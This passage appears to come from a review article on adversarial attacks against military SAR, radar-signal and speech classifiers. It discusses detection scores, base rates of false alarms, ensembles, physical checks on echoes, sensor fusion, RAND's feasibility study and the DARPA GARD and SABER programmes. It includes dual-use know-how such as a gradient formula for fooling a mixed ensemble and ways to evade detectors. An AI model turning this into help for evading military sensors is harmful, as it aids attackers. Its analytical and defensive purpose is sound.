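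$$I=H\Big(\frac1T\sum_i \mathbf p_i\Big)-\frac1T\sum_i H(\mathbf p_i)$$

The score is high when the individual runs are confident but disagree. Ye and colleagues tested the score against their own On-Target Scatterer Attack with one to three scatterers. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it detected 66% to 86% of the attacked MSTAR images, depending on the network and the number of scatterers. At 20%, it detected 81% to 92%.

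They chose the alarm threshold using examples of the same attack, which an operator would not normally have. They also report no attack designed to keep the runs in agreement, although an attacker could attempt this by subtracting a multiple of *I* from the loss being maximised. The method also highlights influential pixels to help an analyst find the scatterers. The 50 most influential of the 7,744 pixels covered between 55% and 91% of the scatterers. All of these images had been attacked, so the test does not measure how often the highlighting would lead an analyst to inspect harmless parts of an ordinary vehicle.

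### When attacks are rare

Half of the images in Ye and colleagues' test sets were attacked, but in service the share could be far smaller. If *q* is the share of attacked images, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{d\,q}{d\,q+f(1-q)}$$

Suppose a surveillance force processes 10,000 vehicle images a day and ten of them have been attacked. A detector that catches 80% of attacked images and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones raises 8 real alarms and 999 false ones. At five minutes per alarm, analysts would spend 84 hours a day checking them.

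Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1%, at the same detection rate, still leaves 100 false alarms for every 8 real ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate must fall to 0.08%. A test with 500 clean images is too small to confirm that rate, because it would produce only 0.4 false alarms on average. Requiring several alarms on the same vehicle would help only if the false alarms were largely independent, but an unusual, harmless vehicle might trigger one every time.

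### Ensembles with two views of a signal

An ensemble combines the outputs of several classifiers. *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks* (Sahay, Brinton and Love, 2021) describes the Assorted Deep Ensemble, in which some networks receive I/Q samples and others receive the signal's Fourier transform. The receiver averages the outputs of eight networks, four for each type of input. Each network also trains on noisy copies of the signals.

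The attacker computed perturbations on a surrogate, VT-CNN2. On four modulations from the 2016 RadioML release, an iterative attack similar to PGD at an SPR of 10 dB cut the surrogate's accuracy to 22.2%. On the same signals, the ensemble was 90.5% accurate, compared with 65.3% for autoencoder pre-training and 25.9% for an ordinary ensemble with one design and one view. The variety of networks therefore mattered more than their number. On the 2018 release, the ensemble was only about as good as autoencoder pre-training.

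Could one perturbation fool all the members? The Fourier transform is linear and reversible, so each change to the samples corresponds to exactly one change to the spectrum. An attacker who knows the ensemble can convert the gradients of the frequency networks back into samples and add them to those of the time-domain networks:

$$\delta\propto\sum_i \nabla L_i(x)+\sum_j F^{*}\,\nabla L_j(Fx)$$

*F* is the Fourier transform, and its conjugate transpose *F*\* performs the conversion. As with several receivers, the attacker has to split the power among the eight members. Restoring the full effect on all of them takes eight times the power (9 dB more) if their gradients are equally strong and unrelated. Gradients of similar networks usually partly align, so the attacker would probably need less power than that.

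Some perturbations transfer between time-domain and frequency-domain networks without being designed to. On the 2018 signals at an SPR of 8 dB, an FGSM perturbation computed on a time-domain network cut that network's accuracy to 25.9% and the frequency-domain network's to 40.4%. Sahay and colleagues did not attack the ensemble as a whole, and it may be less robust to such an attack. In Yuan and Sahay's later work on fingerprints, the spectrogram classifier lost its advantage once the attacker computed perturbations on the spectrogram.

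### Checking whether an echo behaves like an object

A radar can also check whether a suspicious echo is physically consistent. Most of the checks below are proposals based on geometry or electromagnetics and have no measured success rate against attacks on classifiers.

A second receiver in another place can expose a false echo from a repeater jammer. Suppose the jammer delays its signal so that a false point appears a distance *d* behind it. To the original radar, the extra path is 2*d*. A receiver whose direction from the target differs by an angle *β* would measure an extra path of

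$$d\,(1+\cos\beta)$$

for a real object at that point, but still 2*d* for the delayed signal. With *d* = 5 metres and *β* = 60 degrees, the two differ by 2.5 metres, which is more than four of MSTAR's range cells. The jammer could direct a different signal at each receiver, but it would have to know where they all were.

Polarisation, the direction in which a wave's electric field oscillates, offers another check. A radar that sends and receives both horizontal (H) and vertical (V) polarisation measures four complex numbers for each pixel. A repeater with one receiving and one transmitting antenna returns the same polarisation whatever arrives, so its echo satisfies

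$$S_{HH}S_{VV}-S_{HV}S_{VH}=0$$

A three-plate corner reflector returns H and V equally, so this difference is not zero. A thin wire does give zero, so a zero is only a reason for suspicion. A repeater with antennas for both polarisations could also avoid producing a zero. MSTAR's public images have a single polarisation, so they cannot be used to test the idea.

A second frequency band far from the first helps to tell shapes apart. In the scattering-centre model, doubling the frequency doubles the amplitude of a three-plate corner's echo but leaves a sphere's unchanged.

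Corner reflectors bolted to a tank would pass all these checks, because they are real objects. The radar could try to detect them by comparing the classifier's labels from several aspect angles. SAIPAS's four reflectors fooled a classifier on 69% of views. The same reflectors are present in every view, so errors on different views are probably not independent. If they were, three views would all be wrong about a third of the time, and the wrong labels might not agree.

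A radio receiver can separate a drone's signal from that of an attacker on the ground by the direction each arrives from. With two antennas half a wavelength apart, a signal from straight ahead reaches both in phase, while one from 30 degrees to the side arrives a quarter of a cycle apart. The receiver can shift one antenna's signal and subtract it from the other's to cancel the attacker's perturbation. Even with a phase error of 10 degrees, the subtraction weakens the perturbation by 15 dB, and the drone's signal keeps the signal-to-noise ratio it would have with a single antenna. But the receiver must first measure the direction of the attacker's weaker transmission, and the method fails if the drone carries the attacker's transmitter.

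*Radar ECCM for Time-Modulated Metasurface-Induced Electromagnetic Camouflage via Phase-Domain Decoupling* (2026) describes a radar that uses the difference in phase behaviour between a switched metasurface and the target to estimate how the surface has altered the echo. In simulations and experiments, the radar suppressed the false targets and recovered the real one, but the tests did not include an attack on a classifier. In simulation, Kim and colleagues' second receiver worked as a defence only until the attacker designed the perturbation for both receivers. Shor and colleagues did not test their drone's rotor shifts against an attacker who varies the sound.

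### One deceived sensor among several

Combining sensors helps most when their errors are independent. Suppose three sensors are each used to classify a vehicle as a tank or not, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong in 2.8% of cases. If an attacker completely controls one sensor, the vote is wrong whenever at least one of the other two is wrong, which happens in 19% of cases. If an attack fools two sensors at once, the attacker controls the result of every vote.

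A fusion rule that uses confidence can do worse. A common rule multiplies the odds from each sensor, assuming independent evidence and no initial preference. If two honest sensors each give odds of 9 to 1 that the vehicle is a tank, and the deceived one gives 999 to 1 against, the result is

$$9\times 9\times \frac{1}{999}\approx 0.08$$

The system then assigns a probability of 7.5% to the correct answer, although two of the three sensors support it. Limiting how much any one sensor can change the odds would prevent this, but would also discard a sensor's justified confidence when the others have a poor view.

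Learned fusion networks have the same problem, because training on unattacked data does not teach them to give less weight to a usually reliable sensor when it is attacked. In *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020) ran white-box FGSM and PGD attacks on a network that combines colour and thermal images. The attacks used the gradients of the combined network, so they took account of the fusion. The network remained vulnerable even when they attacked only one of the two image types.

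*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020) reports a more favourable result for fusing camera data with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. Fusion made object detection more robust than either sensor alone when the attack affected one of them. Combining the data early in the network worked much better than combining it late against attacks on the whole camera image, but nearly the same against the other three attacks. The two studies are compatible because a fused network can be harder to fool than a single-sensor network and still fail often.

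Adding radar does not necessarily protect a system against attacks on its camera. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests several fusion networks by distorting only the camera's input. Moderate distortion caused severe failures in both object detection and depth estimation, nearly as bad as those caused by the strongest distortion.

An attacker may also find one object that deceives several sensors, since its shape affects all of them. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes 3D-printed objects that evade both cameras and LiDAR, and a 2024 attack that uses a single object against cameras, LiDAR and radar at once. *SoK* (2026), which reviews 48 papers on attacks against vehicle perception, includes work that finds that combining sensors is not a sufficient defense on its own.

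Tests of SAR and optical fusion under attack are hard to find, and none of these vehicle studies includes SAR, radio receivers or microphones. *Boundary-Aligned Contribution Routing for Robust Optical--SAR Object Detection* (2026) improves detection by up to 41.6 points when the optical or SAR image is absent. Research on missing sensors is a poor substitute for attack tests, though, because a missing image is easy to detect, while a deceived sensor still supplies a plausible one.

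An optical camera would be a useful check on SAR if it could see the reflectors an attacker had put on a tank. But the attacker could hide them under a camouflage net that lets radar waves through, or wait for night or cloud, when the camera cannot see them and forces depend on SAR most.

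## Feasibility studies and fielded systems

Most research on these classifiers is about whether an attack can work, but a military planner also has to consider whether an opponent would choose it over simpler methods. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examine this question for the US Department of Defense in a RAND Corporation report, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. They conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the department than academic research implies.

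### RAND's scenario

In the report's scenario, the American side (Blue) is looking for a valuable piece of an opponent's (Red's) equipment. Blue's optical cameras, SAR and signals intelligence collect more data than its analysts can examine. Software therefore searches each feed, a fusion system combines the detections, and people check only the positive results. Red succeeds if the software misses the equipment. Zhang and colleagues leave out decoys and other attempts to cause false alarms.

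They also leave out attacks in which Red breaks into Blue's network and edits the data, because an intruder could do more damage there in other ways. However, *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) says that a cyberattack on the AI part of a system is often more practical than an adversarial perturbation, assuming the attacker has access. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (National Academies, 2023) calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. Cyber defence can't stop someone from bolting a reflector to a tank or switching on a transmitter.

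Zhang and colleagues first measured how much the attacker's knowledge matters, using FGSM and a public set of small everyday photographs. An attacker with full knowledge of the target network cut its accuracy from 73% to 8%. An attacker who knew neither the training data nor the network design trained a surrogate and still cut the accuracy to 18%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the missing knowledge mattered so little because the photographs were so uniform that the surrogate closely resembled the target network.

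They then attached printed patterns to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. The patterns had reduced detection to nearly zero when the team added them in software. On the real Jeep, they interfered with detection only when the drone was below about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could not resolve them clearly from higher up. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a pattern might have to be as large as a football field to work against a distant aircraft. This problem doesn't apply to SAR in the same way, since a SAR can keep its resolution at long range and a small reflector still appears as a bright point.

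They also calculate that if an attack succeeds on 99% of frames, the detector would still find a moving vehicle every 3.3 seconds in 30-frame-per-second video. That assumes the detector's errors are independent, but successive frames are nearly identical, so the errors would probably come in long runs. A SAR satellite may also take only one image as it passes, in which case Red needs the detector to make only one error.

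### Corner reflectors in SAR scenes

The SAR test used a detector, which has to find vehicles in a larger scene as well as identify them. Zhang and colleagues trained it on MSTAR vehicle images pasted onto larger SAR backgrounds. They simulated the echo of a corner reflector one foot (30 cm) wide and added it to the images in software. The table gives the detector's mean average precision (mAP), the average precision described for the drone detectors, averaged over the ten vehicle types.

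| Test scenes | mAP |
| --- | --- |
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflectors at the centre of vehicles | 32% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| Reflectors at the centre of vehicles, after retraining | 56% |

The detector loses precision both when it misses a vehicle and when it finds one but assigns the wrong type, so we can't tell from the fall from 57% to 32% how many vehicles the reflectors hid. Blue still knows that a vehicle is there when the detector only gets its type wrong, so the share of vehicles missed would be a better measure of Red's success.

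The random placement is a useful control, but most of those reflectors probably landed on empty ground, so the result confirms only that a reflector has to be near a vehicle to have an effect. Placing the reflectors at random points on the vehicles would have been a stricter control.

The main test also did not use an adversarial perturbation in the strict sense, because nobody computed the reflectors' position, shape or orientation from the model. In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues searched for the best positions for three reflectors. A published search method kept getting stuck, so they tried every position on a few images and found that the reflectors worked best when concentrated near one vehicle. They give no success rate. Later attacks optimise more than position; SAIPAS, for example, also optimises the reflectors' tilts. The 32% is therefore a poor guide to what a computed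 arrangement could achieve.

Retraining restored almost all of the lost precision, which is the report's strongest evidence for an easy defence. However, Zhang and colleagues used centred reflectors for both retraining and testing, so the attacker had no chance to move them. In simulations by Peng and colleagues, a search could choose new positions for the scatterers, and they still fooled a network trained against them on more than half of the images.

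Zhang and colleagues also raise the practical objection that reflectors attract attention. Conventional software can find bright points in a SAR image without a learned model, and Blue could then send a camera or ask an analyst to look. This objection is persuasive for a lone vehicle in a field, but less so in a town or port, where metal roofs, fences and machinery already produce many bright points.

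### Transmitters that deceive people too

A repeater jammer could, in principle, add noise or false objects anywhere in the SAR image. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a jammer could deceive human analysts as well as software, so an attacker would have no reason to use a perturbation that fools only software. They did not test this, and they note that the jammer must track the radar accurately.

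The argument is convincing for false targets but less so for hiding a vehicle. To hide a vehicle from an analyst, the jammer has to cancel the vehicle's echo, which takes timing accurate to picoseconds, or bury it in noise, which reveals the jamming. A few added bright points might confuse a classifier without cancellation or noise. Red might therefore prefer an adversarial signal if it can add echoes but not cancel them, especially if Blue's analysts never look at images in which the software found nothing.

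### The speaker-recognition test

For signals intelligence, Zhang and colleagues studied intercepted speech. Public voice recordings are plentiful, and studying speech let them keep the report unclassified. They did not study radar signals, so the report has no results on emitter identification.

The study used recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers and a network that identifies a speaker from a list of known voices. It compared an audio version of the Carlini-Wagner attack with three simple changes to the recordings.

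| Change to the recording | Speaker correctly identified |
| --- | --- |
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Reduced sampling rate | 32% |

Reducing the sampling rate by only 10% significantly degraded identification. An attacker can do this without any knowledge of the defender's network, and Zhang and colleagues say a listener would not notice the difference. They conclude from results like these that simpler methods are often cheaper, more practical and more effective than adversarial attacks.

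The comparison is unfair to the Carlini-Wagner attack. Zhang and colleagues computed the perturbation against a network that transcribes speech, then tested it on the network that identifies speakers, so the fall to 70% came from an attack on a different model. A perturbation computed on the speaker network itself would probably have done more damage. They also did not match the power of the static to that of the perturbation. In the equal-power comparison on modulation recognisers, the computed signal did far more damage than noise.

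The simple changes are also easier to detect. When Zhang and colleagues plotted statistical features of the recordings, those with static, low volume or a reduced sampling rate formed separate groups, while those with the Carlini-Wagner perturbation were much harder to distinguish. Blue could also counter the most effective change, the reduced sampling rate, by training on many sampling rates or converting every recording to the same low rate.

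It is unclear whether the perturbation would survive a radio link. Zhang and colleagues sent altered and unaltered recordings through a cheap software-defined radio, but both came out too noisy for the transcription network, so the failure can't be attributed to the perturbation. They cite a newer black-box attack on speaker recognition, FAKEBOB, which succeeded over the air in 70% to 100% of tests, but caution that such tests usually take place in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone. They concede that attacks on speech systems may be approaching practical use, whereas their conclusion about SAR is more reassuring.

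### Combining the three sensors

Zhang and colleagues expect that combining sensors would defeat most attacks, because a pattern painted on a vehicle does not change its radar echo or radio transmissions. If detection by any one of the three sensors is enough to alert Blue, Red has to hide from all three. The drawback is that Blue also has to deal with false alarms from all three.

Zhang and colleagues advise against a simple majority vote among sensors, citing a fatal accident in 2018. An Uber test car with a camera, radar and LiDAR hit a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. In the last 5.6 seconds before the collision, the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each change erased the record of her movement, so the software could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a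 majority vote would have failed too. They recommend that a fusion system keep track of each object over time, even when its label changes.

The accident shows that several sensors can fail on the same unusual object, although it involved no attack. The claim that attacks affect only one type of sensor is also out of date, since one object deceived cameras, LiDAR and radar together in the 2024 attack on vehicle perception.

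### The case against RAND's conclusion

Zhang and colleagues base much of their scepticism on what Red would have to know, but some of those requirements have become less demanding. They point out that Red cannot control the angle from which Blue looks. However, Red can use SAIPAS without knowing the radar's direction, and the over-the-air attack on drone detectors worked without synchronisation. Neither result is conclusive, because SAIPAS exists only in simulation and the drone test covered 3 metres.

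The defence they recommend depends on noticing the attack. They describe Blue's response as a cycle of detecting a threat, developing a countermeasure and deploying it. They estimate days to weeks to develop the countermeasure, hours to install new software and weeks to train personnel. They give no estimate for detection time, which depends on luck, statistical alerts and how often people check the system's work. They argue that Red can use an attack only once if Blue discovers it, but concede that Blue is at a disadvantage against attacks that make its software miss things, since these are meant to go unnoticed.

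Their scenario makes this problem worse because people review only positive detections. Suppose Blue also spot-checks one in every 1,000 images in which the software found nothing, and a disguised vehicle appears in 20 images. An analyst would have about a 2% chance of seeing any of those 20, and would still have to recognise the vehicle in a SAR image. A second sensor that detects the vehicle would raise the alarm much sooner, so fusion may be more valuable for discovering attacks than for outvoting the affected sensor.

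The report is most convincing as a warning against treating fooling rates as a measure of military risk. It is weaker evidence that computed attacks on SAR or radio classifiers would fail, because its SAR test used unoptimised reflectors and its signals test did not include a radio classifier. Zhang and colleagues caution that they tried only a few combinations of model and attack.

### GARD and its public results

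The American defence research agency DARPA has run two programmes on this problem. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), developed defences. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), the Pentagon requested 10 million dollars for it in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending. By then, DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said GARD had built state-of-the-art defences against both noise patterns and physically realizable attacks.

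GARD's public products include a testbed called Armory, a software library of attacks and defences, a dataset for studying physical patches, and training material, according to DARPA's *GARD* page. Armory lets researchers test a defence repeatedly against known attacks (DARPA, 2021).

The Armory testbed's *So2Sat Multimodal Image Classification Baseline Evaluation* covers a classifier that receives paired optical and SAR images, so its results are directly relevant to RAND's advice to combine sensors. The classifier was right on 58.3% of 1,000 test examples without an attack and on none when an adversarial patch covered part of either the optical or the SAR image. A defence lowered accuracy without an attack to 55.6% and left accuracy under attack at zero. Even the smallest patch tested, with a size ratio of 0.05, reduced accuracy to zero.

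This is a digital-input test, and So2Sat's satellite images show types of landscape, not vehicles. The published table also has no random-patch control. But it is one of the few public tests of an attack on SAR as part of a combined system, and the untouched image gave no protection. A system that classifies each image separately and then compares the answers, as RAND recommends, might do better.

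### SABER and military red teams

DARPA's second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), builds a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), programme manager Nathaniel Bastian says there is no well-developed way to assess deployed AI-enabled battlefield systems. DARPA planned the programme as a single 24-month phase.

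Bastian says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that the red team spends four months planning and nine months on exercises against unmanned ground vehicles, then repeats the exercises with drones. He criticises earlier work for concentrating on the model, because an attacker can also target the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the software that prepares the data.

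DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes test exercises that each last at least seven days. The red team receives anything from full access to the target to almost no information about it, and has to consider effects on several sensors at once. DARPA also plans to experiment with how noticeable the attacks are. These conditions address several gaps in the published research, including RAND's.

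However, the results may reveal little about radar, radio or sonar classifiers. The ground vehicles carry cameras and LiDAR, and the drones carry ordinary and thermal cameras. One question in the document mentions radar on the ground vehicles, but none mentions SAR, electronic-warfare receivers or sonar. The programme's scope also excludes making the tested systems more robust, although the red team will share what it learns.

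SABER is still under way. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reports a $3.9 million contract in February 2026 for physical, cyber and electronic-warfare techniques. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests, so its work should continue into 2028. No results from SABER seem to be public as of October 2026, and outsiders may eventually see only some of them, because the programme is classified Secret and researchers need DARPA's approval to publish.

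### Fielded systems and incidents

Official statements confirm that the United States uses AI to handle intelligence in combat, but they can be vague about what the software does. Seck (2026), in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, reports Senate testimony by Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command. Conley said AI tools had been warning aircraft crews of Iranian threats within two to three seconds, which would have taken people 20 to 30 minutes. He also confirmed that the Air Force uses AI to help analysts process large amounts of data, including video.

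Neither statement mentions a learned classifier for SAR images, radar signals or sonar. The warning tool relays intelligence that other systems have collected, and a conventional program or a human analyst might have identified the threats. Zhang and colleagues quote American military doctrine from 2013 that describes signals intelligence processing as increasingly automated, but automation need not involve a neural network. An outsider cannot tell from such statements whether fielded systems contain classifiers that the published attacks could target.

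According to DARPA's *SABER* page, adversarial attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", and the security risks of AI on the battlefield remain largely unknown. If that is correct, no operational attack on a radar, sonar or radio classifier has been publicly confirmed. However, the page is undated, and an agency would not disclose a secret success or a weakness in its own forces on a public website.

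Even the victim might not know that an attack had happened. If a classifier misses a vehicle, the cause could be an unusual viewing angle, a conventional decoy or an ordinary error. To confirm an adversarial attack, investigators would need the recorded sensor data and the exact version of the classifier. They would then have to show that the suspicious reflectors or signal caused the error, and that randomly placed reflectors or noise of the same power would not have. Armed forces have little reason to publish such an investigation, since the opponent would learn which attack had worked. The attacker also has a reason to keep quiet, because disclosure would prompt the victim to retrain the classifier.
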